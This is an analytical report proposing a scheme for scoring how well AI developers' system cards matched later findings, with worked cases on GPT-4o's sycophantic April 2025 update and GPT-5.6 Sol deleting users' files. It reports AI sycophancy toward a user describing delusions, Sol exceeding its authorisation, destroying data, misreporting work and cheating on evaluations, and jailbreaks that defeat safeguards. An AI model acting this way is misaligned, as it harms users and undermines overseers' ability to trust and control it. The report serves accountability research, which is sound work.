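# Classifying gaps between what AI developers disclose and what outsiders later find

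## What developers disclose and what it is compared with

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known problems, risk ratings and safeguards. After publication, other people learn more about the model by using it, studying it or suffering from its mistakes. In this report, a later finding is a confirmed result or event that becomes public after the developer's disclosure and bears on the same problem in the same system. Comparing the two can show that the developer did not disclose the problem, disclosed it but gave it too little weight, described it accurately, or overstated it.

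### Inside a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July 2026, is a useful example because it is long, recent and has most of the usual parts of a system card. It covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI begins with a summary of the six "most important things to know", nearly all of which concern hacking ability and safeguards. For example, OpenAI reports that the models are a step up in cybersecurity but fall short of its highest risk level, and that it tested safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. The summary also includes one warning about the models' own conduct, in the second half of an item that begins with cyber capability. GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". The summary does not give those rates.

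Most of the tests that developers report are pre-deployment evaluations, which a developer or an invited outsider runs on a model before release to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. In a typical one, OpenAI gives the models difficult conversations drawn from real use and measures the share of answers that follow its content rules. In the PDF edition of the card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.800 for graphic gore and Luna scores 0.585, so the share of failing answers roughly doubled, from 20% to 41.5%. Below the table, OpenAI writes that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones "with the exception of gore", which is true, but only the table shows how large the exception is. The scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly and ran it without the filters it uses in its products.

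OpenAI also forecasts how its models will behave in use. It takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, removes the last reply, has Sol write a new one and grades the result automatically. From this it estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. To test the method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what users or the developer wanted. Such forecasts should be the easiest claims in a card to check afterwards, at least for someone who has the traffic data. However, OpenAI did not check its previous set. It said its method had changed so much since the GPT-5.5 card that a fair check was infeasible, and it promised to prioritise such checks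 in future cards.

The card rates the acts of coding agents, which are models that program with little supervision, on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Level 4 is only for acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI reports no level 4 acts by Sol. Anyone who later compares an incident with the card has to match both the kind of act and its severity.

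Developers also disclose risk ratings. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability that a developer sets in advance, and at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI cannot observe that directly before a release, so it uses substitute tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that it usually sets near the score of a strong human expert. Sol scored 55.5% on troubleshooting questions in virology, above the indicative threshold of 31%, but only 43.5% on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, below the indicative threshold of 54%. The models passed three of the four indicative thresholds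 for High and none of the three for Critical, and OpenAI decided to treat all the models as High as a precaution. Because the evidence is indirect, a rating of this kind can be too high or too low.

Part of the evidence comes from third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's model without belonging to the developer. Five have sections of their own in the GPT-5.6 card:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk;
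- Irregular, a security laboratory;
- the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body;
- METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own;
- Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming.

Some of the outside testers' results are unflattering to OpenAI. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, which defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and it expected further testing to find similar ones. METR caught Sol cheating on its tasks so often that it did not consider its own measurement robust. However, the METR section is OpenAI's summary, with a link to METR's full report. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which lets the company decide which findings to include. The chapter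 on safeguards is also a summary, based on an internal report with details that, in OpenAI's view, would help attackers.

### Disclosure outside the card, and changes to it

Developers also disclose problems in risk reports, where they argue how much danger their models pose and whether their safeguards suffice, and in incident reports, where they describe something that has already gone wrong. Blog posts may include figures of their own. For example, OpenAI reported in a web post that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company also set up a web page of test results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* contrasted this page, which OpenAI was to keep updating, with system cards,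 which describe safety at launch.

Prior disclosure is everything the developer had said publicly about a problem before the later finding became public. A search of the card alone is not enough to show that a problem was undisclosed.

Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller related model ran to 122 pages, with a separate 25-page report on safeguards. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages. The institute found no content on safety tests in DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on its R1 model, and no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. These figures are more than a year old and cover one release per company, but they illustrate a lasting problem. A comparison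 that counted only false statements would favour companies that publish nothing, because they make no statements that could be false.

Cards also change after publication. The GPT-5.6 card began as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, when a small group of partners had access to the models. That version had five summary claims. On 9 July OpenAI added a sixth, about stronger protection against adaptive attacks, in which it claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. On 3 August it added a passage about GPT-Red, its automated attacker for testing resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). The web page has a change log and a dated note at the new passage, but the publication date under the title is still 9 July. A PDF saved on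 release day does not include the GPT-Red passage.

Developers can amend system cards within days of publishing them. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded a note by OpenAI that it had updated the GPT-5.5 card one day after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A reader who judged the card by its October text would wrongly credit OpenAI with having published that caution on release day. The relevant version for a comparison is the one that was online just before the finding came out.

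A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card subtitled "August Updates", introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary ChatGPT use on 6 August. Users of Codex, the company's coding tool, and of ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. Sol's gore score is 0.708 in the July card and 0.765 in the August one, but the difference is hard to interpret because OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and warns against comparing scores across cards. A mid-August complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to either version unless it is known which product the user had open. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's cards, can also be confusing because it files another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addendum to the Astra card.

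### Where later findings come from

Many outside findings come from ordinary use, because customers run far more tasks than tests cover. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million tasks by customers would produce about a hundred instances. Users know what happened to them but seldom know how often it happens to others. Developers use such reports in testing. For example, OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models.

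Independent researchers can measure how often a result occurs, because they run the same task many times under stated conditions, but they usually have only the public product and what the company has published about it. Contracted testers and government institutes often see more. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its automated safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, neither of which a real attacker would have. Such access makes testers somewhat dependent on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Results that the developer publishes in its card count as prior disclosure, and anything further that the tester publishes afterwards counts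 as a later finding.

The victims of an incident may be the first to notice it. A company whose servers an AI agent has entered holds logs that the developer may lack, but it may not know which model was involved or what instructions the agent had. Journalists with sources inside a developer can learn what its staff knew before publication, which nobody can establish by testing from outside, but their readers can seldom check the source. Developers also keep looking for problems, and OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's external work that involves tools. With that much data, the company will often see a problem first, and the public then learns of it when the company chooses to publish.

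### Why the comparison matters

Readers outside the company can rarely repeat the tests in a card. OpenAI has never published the questions from a biology test it developed with Gryphon Scientific, and its forecasts require users' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues add that public information seldom shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want outside auditors to have secure access to confidential material, so that developers no longer grade "their own homework". Until such audits are common, the accuracy of a company's earlier reports is one of the few reasons readers have to trust its next one. That record is weaker evidence than an audit, but anyone can check it without the company's permission.

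People already judge developers by their past, but mostly from one memorable case, which is poor evidence. Take two imaginary developers, each with 50 claims that outsiders can check. The careful one gets 5% of its claims badly wrong, and the careless one 20%. If the errors are independent, the careful developer still has a 92% chance of at least one bad failure (1 − 0.95^50), and the careless one is almost certain to have one. A reader who hears that a company's card was badly wrong about something therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of company it is. Hearing that a claim held up is hardly more informative, since a random claim holds up 95% of the time for the careful developer and 80% for the careless one. Counting the failures does distinguish them, because the careful developer would have two or three in 50 and the careless one about ten.

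One faulty test method can make several claims wrong at once, so 50 claims may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Newspapers also report striking failures but not dull confirmations, so a tally of news reports would repeat the mistake of judging by one scandal. A scored record could do better if cases are included by a rule fixed beforehand and accurate disclosures count as much as inaccurate ones.

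## How to score a case

The four classes are a proposal, not an established standard. They draw on published rubrics for auditing safety claims and on OpenAI's checks of its own forecasts.

A case pairs one claim with one finding about one problem in one system. Cases have to be this narrow because a system card contains dozens of claims, and one incident can bear on several of them. Suppose an AI agent books a flight that the customer did not want and then reports that it booked nothing. This incident makes two cases, because the booking is compared with what the developer had disclosed about unrequested actions, and the false report with what the developer had disclosed about honesty. The developer may have described one problem well and omitted the other. If the developer had disclosed nothing relevant to a case, the scorer writes "none" in place of the claim.

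### The order of questions

The scorer takes four questions in order:

1. Has anyone confirmed the finding?
2. Do the claim and the finding concern the same version of the model, under comparable conditions?
3. Did the developer name the problem beforehand?
4. How does the frequency or severity that the developer stated compare with what others found?

A finding counts as confirmed if the developer has acknowledged it, someone independent has reproduced it, or it appears in logs that a third party can inspect. A screenshot on social media is not enough, because the person who posted it may have cropped out the instructions that produced the answer. Unconfirmed cases stay pending and count neither for nor against the developer.

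The version matters because a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" can cover two models in use at the same time. Conditions include the tools the model had, its standing instructions and the kind of request. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that hand-written or adversarial test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. A failure rate on such prompts therefore can't be compared with a rate in ordinary use, and a case that relies on that comparison can't be scored. The requirement is looser if the developer never mentioned the problem, because one confirmed event in normal use is then enough to show that the problem exists.

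A developer has named a problem if a competent reader of its prior disclosure would have expected a problem of that kind. The developer need not have predicted the exact event, but a general disclaimer does not count. OpenAI's website had a small warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and if that counted, no error by ChatGPT could be undisclosed. If the developer did not name the problem, the case is undisclosed and the scorer can skip the last question.

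### When both sides give rates

The simplest comparison is to divide the rate outsiders found by the rate the developer stated. A case counts as underweighted if the ratio is above 3, overstated if it is below 1/3, and accurate otherwise. Both limits correspond to a threefold error.

The cut-off of 3 is a convention, but there are reasons not to set it much lower or higher. A cut-off of 1.5, the median error of OpenAI's forecasts of misaligned behaviour, would mark about half of those forecasts as wrong even though the method was working normally. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-5.5* system card that its estimates sometimes have "significant biases". A cut-off of 10 would be too loose, since a developer could state a rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 1,100 and still be scored as accurate. Whoever keeps the record should also publish the counts at cut-offs of 2 and 5, to show whether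 the conclusions depend on the cut-off.

Small tests are also harder to score. In the invented examples below, a developer states that a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and outsiders then run their own tests. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that the result leaves plausible. A case gets a class only if the whole interval falls within that class.

| Conversations tested | Failures found | Ratio | 95% interval | Class |
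|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | Not scorable |
| 200,000 | 80 | 4 | 3.2 to 5.0 | Underweighted |
| 200,000 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Accurately disclosed |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.28 | Overstated |

The top two rows have the same ratio, but four failures are too few to distinguish a rate close to the stated one from a rate ten times higher. The scorer can still note that the result in the top row rules out overstatement. The intervals assume that failures are independent and that the stated rate is exact. If the developer measured its rate on a small sample, the intervals should be wider.

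Overstatement is much harder to prove than understatement when a problem is rare. Ten failures in 10,000 conversations would give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4 failures per 10,000, enough to class the claim as underweighted. Outsiders would need about 111,000 conversations to class it as overstated, even if they found no failures. Even when scorers apply the rule fairly, the record will therefore tend to miss overstated warnings about rare problems.

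A single incident can't show how often something happens. If a developer has said that something happens once in 10,000 tasks and it happens to one customer, the incident is consistent with the claim. The scorer then needs to either get more data or compare the incident's severity with what the developer disclosed.

### When there are no rates

Many claims have no number attached. The assurance by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 rarely oversteps the user's intent offers nothing to divide by. In such cases the scorer compares severity, using a ladder with steps far enough apart that two people would usually choose the same one:

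- **Nuisance:** the user notices the problem and corrects it within minutes.
- **Recoverable harm:** someone loses money, work or time but can get back to where they were.
- **Lasting harm to one person or organisation:** for example, a leak of confidential records or a dangerous medical decision.
- **Lasting harm to many people or organisations.**

The scorer assigns a step to the developer's description and a step to the finding. An act that caused no damage only because of luck goes on the step for the damage it would ordinarily cause. If the finding is on a higher step than the description, the case is underweighted. If either one could go on two steps and the choice would change the class, the case is not scorable, as with a wide interval.

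A scorer could instead rate OpenAI's models on the company's own scale from 0 to 4, but other companies do not have to use that scale, and a borrowed scale is useful only if its definitions are available. The blogger thezvi complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI had measured how well its classifiers detect "Level 3" conduct in that model without defining the level. OpenAI did describe Level 3 in the GPT-5.6 card.

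One event can prove that a developer set severity too low, but proving that it set severity too high takes more than a mild event, because a warning that a model might cause lasting harm can be correct even if many incidents are minor. To call such a warning overstated, the scorer needs evidence at least as good as the developer's that the severe outcome never or hardly ever occurs under the conditions in the warning.

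### Two meanings of "underweighted"

A developer can understate a problem, or it can state the problem correctly and then act as if it did not matter. For example, a card might report that a shopping agent orders the wrong item in 1 of 50 tasks. If outsiders find 1 in 10 on a large sample, the developer understated the error rate, and the scorer marks the case "underweighted: size". If they find 1 in 48, the figure was sound, but the developer may still have let the agent spend without a limit or a confirmation step. In that case, the scorer marks it "underweighted: decision".

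The decision code should apply only if the developer broke its own published rule, or if it rated the problem as serious and provided no safeguard against it. Otherwise, scorers could easily use the code to record that they would have run the company differently. Published rules are often too loose for this test. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' rulebooks for severe risks, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they have kept their promises. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best current practice of every competitor would reach only 54%. The decision code will therefore apply less often than it perhaps should, which will benefit companies with vague rules.

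The two codes need separate totals. Errors of size help readers judge whether to believe the figures in the next card. Decision errors are evidence of how the company handles a problem it has measured correctly, which matters more to a customer deciding whether to rely on its safeguards.

### What the developer knew

Undisclosed cases get one of three sub-codes: known to the developer, not known, or not established. A developer knew of a problem if someone whose job included judging the model recognised it and told colleagues before the public found out. Good evidence is an internal document, an admission, or matching accounts from several people with direct knowledge.

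A score of "not known" also requires evidence, such as a detailed description of the tests that missed the problem. If the company only denies knowing, the score stays at the default, "not established". The distinction matters because a company that misses problems needs better tests, while one that finds problems and leaves them out needs a different rule about what it publishes.

Knowledge inside a company never counts as disclosure. A tester's warning in a private channel can change a case's sub-code, but it cannot change the case from undisclosed to underweighted, because a competent outsider could not have read it.

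### Dates, lags and discoverers

Six dates go into the record:

- **Release:** the day on which outside users first got this version.
- **Start of behaviour:** the first known instance, which replaces the release date if the model was unreleased.
- **Developer awareness:** the day on which the developer first recognised the problem.
- **Outside discovery:** the day on which anyone outside first recognised it.
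- **Public knowledge:** the day on which an interested stranger could first have read about it.
- **Acknowledgement:** the developer's first public statement that the problem exists.

The discovery lag is the time from a model's release until the public learns of the behaviour. For an unreleased model, it starts when the behaviour does. The withholding interval is the time from when the developer learns of the behaviour until the public does, or zero if the public knew first. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March. A contracted tester notices a fault on 10 March and informs the company on 12 March, a newspaper reports it on 1 June, and the company confirms it on 3 June. The discovery lag is 92 days and the withholding interval is 81. The tester found the fault in nine days, so most of the lag reflects silence about the fault rather than difficulty in finding it. The company acknowledged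 the fault two days after the newspaper report.

"Withholding" does not imply a bad motive. A company may withhold information about a security hole until it has fixed it, and that time still counts toward the lag. If sources give only a range of dates, the lag should also be a range.

The discoverer is the party that first recognised the problem: the developer, a contracted evaluator, a government institute, an independent researcher, an affected third party, a user, or a journalist with inside sources. The scorer also notes who first made the problem public, because the two often differ. In the invented example, the contracted evaluator is the discoverer, although a newspaper made the fault public.

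Sometimes a developer finds a problem after release and publishes it. These cases stay in the record but are counted separately from outside findings. A company chooses which of its own discoveries to publish, and combining the two counts would make the company that searched hardest and published most look the least reliable.

### A worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend users complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them regardless of merit. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic encouragement. *Ex-OpenAI CEO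 and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (VentureBeat, 2025) includes a more worrying example, in which the model responded with praise and support to a test message from someone who said they had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. It first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem after a service outage.

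According to the second account, OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, and reward signals determine which kinds become more likely. The company believed that the new changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

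Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

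Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gave a less innocent account in the *New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the update, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

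#### The score

OpenAI confirmed the finding when it withdrew the update. The version and conditions also match, because users complained about the same product that OpenAI had just described in its release notes.

Whether OpenAI had named the problem is less clear. The GPT-4o system card dates from August 2024, eight months before the update, so it could not have reported the update's effects. In the 25 April release note, OpenAI told users that "subtle changes" had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The wording still online matches what BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quoted at the time, so OpenAI does not appear to have rewritten it.

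This case belongs in the undisclosed class, though there is an argument for "underweighted" because a competent reader would have expected some flattery from ChatGPT. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, told them not to flatter users, and the company admitted that its products did not yet fully follow those rules. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (21 April 2025) also noted that OpenAI staff had told The Verge in February that removing sycophancy was a priority. But the problem here is the sharp increase caused by one update, and readers had no reason to expect more flattery from a company that had promised to reduce it. OpenAI conceded on 2 May that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes.

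The sub-code depends on how the conflict between the sources is resolved. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, which suggests that testers felt a vague unease but had not identified the fault. Three employees, however, remembered a channel devoted to sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test reports omitted a problem that the team was discussing elsewhere. OpenAI did say that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy "for a while". The employees' matching accounts satisfy the rule for "known", but the employees are anonymous and their accounts became public seven months later. The best entry is "known to the developer", marked as contested.

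The discoverer code follows from that choice. If the employees are right, OpenAI's own staff recognised the problem first and users were only the first to make it public. A scorer who accepted OpenAI's narrower account would enter "user" as the discoverer and "not established" as the sub-code, but the class would stay the same.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | 24 to 25 April 2025 |
| Start of behaviour | With the release, for this version |
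| Developer awareness | Before release, according to employees; by 27 April, according to OpenAI |
| Outside discovery | 25 to 27 April |
| Public knowledge | 25 to 27 April |
| Acknowledgement | 27 April at the latest |

The acknowledgement was a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which VentureBeat dated to Sunday night. The Decoder also quoted him as admitting that the updated model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. He may have written that before the Sunday post.

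The discovery lag is short, at most three days, because the fault appeared in ordinary conversation and hundreds of millions of people used the product. The withholding interval is zero by OpenAI's account, but by the employees' account it is at least about a day, and probably longer, since the team raised its concerns before the launch decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no date for the Slack channel, so the interval has no firm upper limit.

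#### What belongs to other cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, released on 27 March, was sycophantic too, which makes it a separate case. Altman's post blamed "the last couple of" updates, and eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* connected complaints about an overeager ChatGPT with the March update. Those complaints were public by 21 April, so the discovery lag is at most 25 days. A scorer who merged the two versions would wrongly conclude that the problem ended with the rollback.

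The same reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases don't show how severe the April fault was, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the reporters' evidence covers a much longer period and other versions. A case belongs in the record only if someone can connect the harm to a particular version and an earlier claim about that version.

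### What other rubrics measure

Most published rubrics score a disclosure on its contents and don't require a later finding. The most detailed, in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), gives a claim 0 to 4 points in each of eight categories, including evidence about capability, safeguards, outside challenge and plans for revision. Each category has a weight, from 10 for scope to 18 for safeguards and remaining risk, and the weights add up to 100. A claim with 2 of the 4 points for safeguards earns half the weight, or 9. In Samadi's worked example, OpenAI's promise to publish the results of its risk assessments scores 61 out of 100.

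Samadi attaches a separate label for confidence in the underlying evidence, because a document can be well organised while the evidence stays secret. That label would help anyone reading a card on release day, and the four classes have no equivalent. Samadi also gives credit for explaining a redaction properly, which the four classes do not. But a well-documented claim that turns out to be wrong would score highly on Samadi's rubric and badly here, and a thinly documented claim can still turn out to be right.

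Other audits have measured whether claims have enough support or detail for outsiders to assess them. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* did this for 61 claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated the support for 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports on a three-point scale, and found that only 38.1% of all claims and 26.3% of safety claims were well supported. In the four-class scheme, a claim too vague to test is not scorable, whether the reason is poor wording, missing methods or secret data.

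*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form on which evaluators would justify their choices, state their limitations and assumptions, and give six kinds of information about method and context. If evaluators routinely filled in such forms, far fewer cases would fail on comparability, because a scorer could see the conditions under which each side ran its evaluation.

The ratio test most closely resembles the comparison OpenAI can make between its forecasts and real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's paper on the method, focuses on categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the forecast was closer to the later rate than an assumption of no change was. A summary of the company's GPT-5.4 study, which has the same title, reports that the method correctly predicted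 the direction of such changes 92% of the time.

These comparisons use far more data than outsiders normally have, and they can detect small errors that a cut-off of 3 would ignore. But OpenAI makes the forecast, measures the result and decides what to publish. It also has to know what to look for. Before the April 2025 update, it had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no forecast to check against later traffic.

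## GPT-5.6 Sol: a warning about destructive actions, then deleted files

OpenAI did test GPT-5.6 for destructive actions, and published a warning about them almost two weeks before the general release on 9 July 2026. Within days of the release, several programmers reported that Sol, the flagship model, had deleted their files or data. This case is harder to score than the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had described the problem but also assured readers that it was rare.

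### The warning in the card

OpenAI described this problem in the same words in the preview card of 26 June and the full card of 9 July. In the summary, it wrote that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to overstep what the user wanted, for example by doing things the user had not requested, "though absolute rates remain low".

The alignment chapter describes how OpenAI compared the two models by simulating their use on records of coding work inside the company. An automated monitor graded the results on the 0-to-4 severity scale. Sol more often took level 3 actions, which a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol.

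OpenAI attributed the behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions. Sol tended to treat any action as allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. As a result, it sometimes got around restrictions, carelessly took destructive actions outside the task or misreported its work. OpenAI said most of these acts were minor, but a few were more serious, such as deleting important data.

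In one case from the monitoring, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected. OpenAI does not give this example a severity level, but its list of level 3 acts includes deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval.

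OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol's work as a coding agent, "particularly over long trajectories" (long runs of steps). This advice appears in the alignment chapter but not in the summary. The chapter also has a chart of level 3 behaviour, but OpenAI does not state in the text how low the "low" rates are. OpenAI also cautions that the results are more informative about risk inside the company than about safety outside it, because customers use the model differently.

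### The data-destruction test

OpenAI also tested whether the models could finish a difficult task without overwriting a user's changes and data, which the testers had planted as obstacles. The first row below gives the score for leaving the changes and data alone, and the second gives the score for doing that and also solving the task correctly.

| Score | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
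| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and solved the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

OpenAI called Sol "strong at avoiding data overwrites" and its first score "slightly below" that of GPT-5.5. But Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about 40%. Luna did so in 27% of runs, more than double GPT-5.5's rate. Sol matches GPT-5.5 on the combined score only because it solved slightly more of the tasks in which it left the data alone (53% against 50%). The testers designed the task to be hard, so these figures don't show how often the models overwrite data in ordinary use.

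In the same passage, OpenAI disclosed that it had released earlier models with extra instructions that helped them avoid overwriting data. It said that for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, so that the models could work more autonomously without "extra cautious prompting".

### Three complaints

Matt Shumer, a technology investor who runs the startup OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* quotes his 13 July post, which said the loss had happened three days earlier, the day after the general release. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently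 instead of moving them to the Trash.

Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, reported losing a production database, which holds a service's live data. In his screenshot, Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Lemos had also used full-access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* recounts that he at first blamed Shumer's loss on overly broad permissions, but changed his mind when he lost data himself.

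Joey Kudish, another developer, said that Sol completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work, which started deleting files from his home directory, where his personal files are kept. Kudish had backups and recovered. Ticong doesn't report Kudish's permission setting or what Shumer and Lemos had asked Sol to do, so readers can't tell how far Sol departed from Shumer's and Lemos's instructions.

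People give an agent access to all their files for ordinary reasons, and granting that access is not a request to delete them. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had lost about 240 GB said they had turned on full access because the agent could not create files in its restricted environment without running scripts.

### OpenAI's explanation and its fixes

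On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind Codex. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. In the most common case, the user had enabled full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox (which confines an agent to a restricted environment) or auto review (which checks high-risk actions and rejects them). The model tried to define a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the home directory. It made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory instead.

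Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but the deletion could happen this way. An agent points `$HOME` to a scratch folder, does its work, and cleans up by deleting whatever `$HOME` points to. If the new value applied only in one command session and the deletion runs in another, `$HOME` still points to the user's real home folder, and the agent deletes the user's files.

This explanation fits Shumer's loss and perhaps Kudish's. It does not explain how Sol emptied a database by running tests, and the words "most commonly" allow for other causes.

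Sottiaux also wrote that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even when a user had switched off the protections, and that such deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He promised a detailed post-mortem and announced three measures: an updated developer message, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the software around the model. A developer message is a set of instructions to the model, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* described the update as a change to developer documentation. If the new text tells Sol to be careful with deletions, OpenAI has brought back the kind of prompting it had dropped for GPT-5.6.

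Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short news item of 20 August, reports that OpenAI later patched the fault. It describes a cleanup routine for temporary folders that deleted real files, which matches Sottiaux's account. Because the news item is second-hand, a scorer should record the fix as reported but not confirmed.

On 25 August, OpenAI's web edition of the card still had the July wording on overreach and data destruction, and those passages did not mention the deleted home directories. The separate card that OpenAI published on 6 August for the new ChatGPT versions has no section on overreach or data destruction.

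### Why the complaints cannot settle the rate

Several people could lose their files even if deletions were rare. At 1 deletion in 100,000 sessions, a million sessions would produce about ten deletions, and some of the people affected would post about it.

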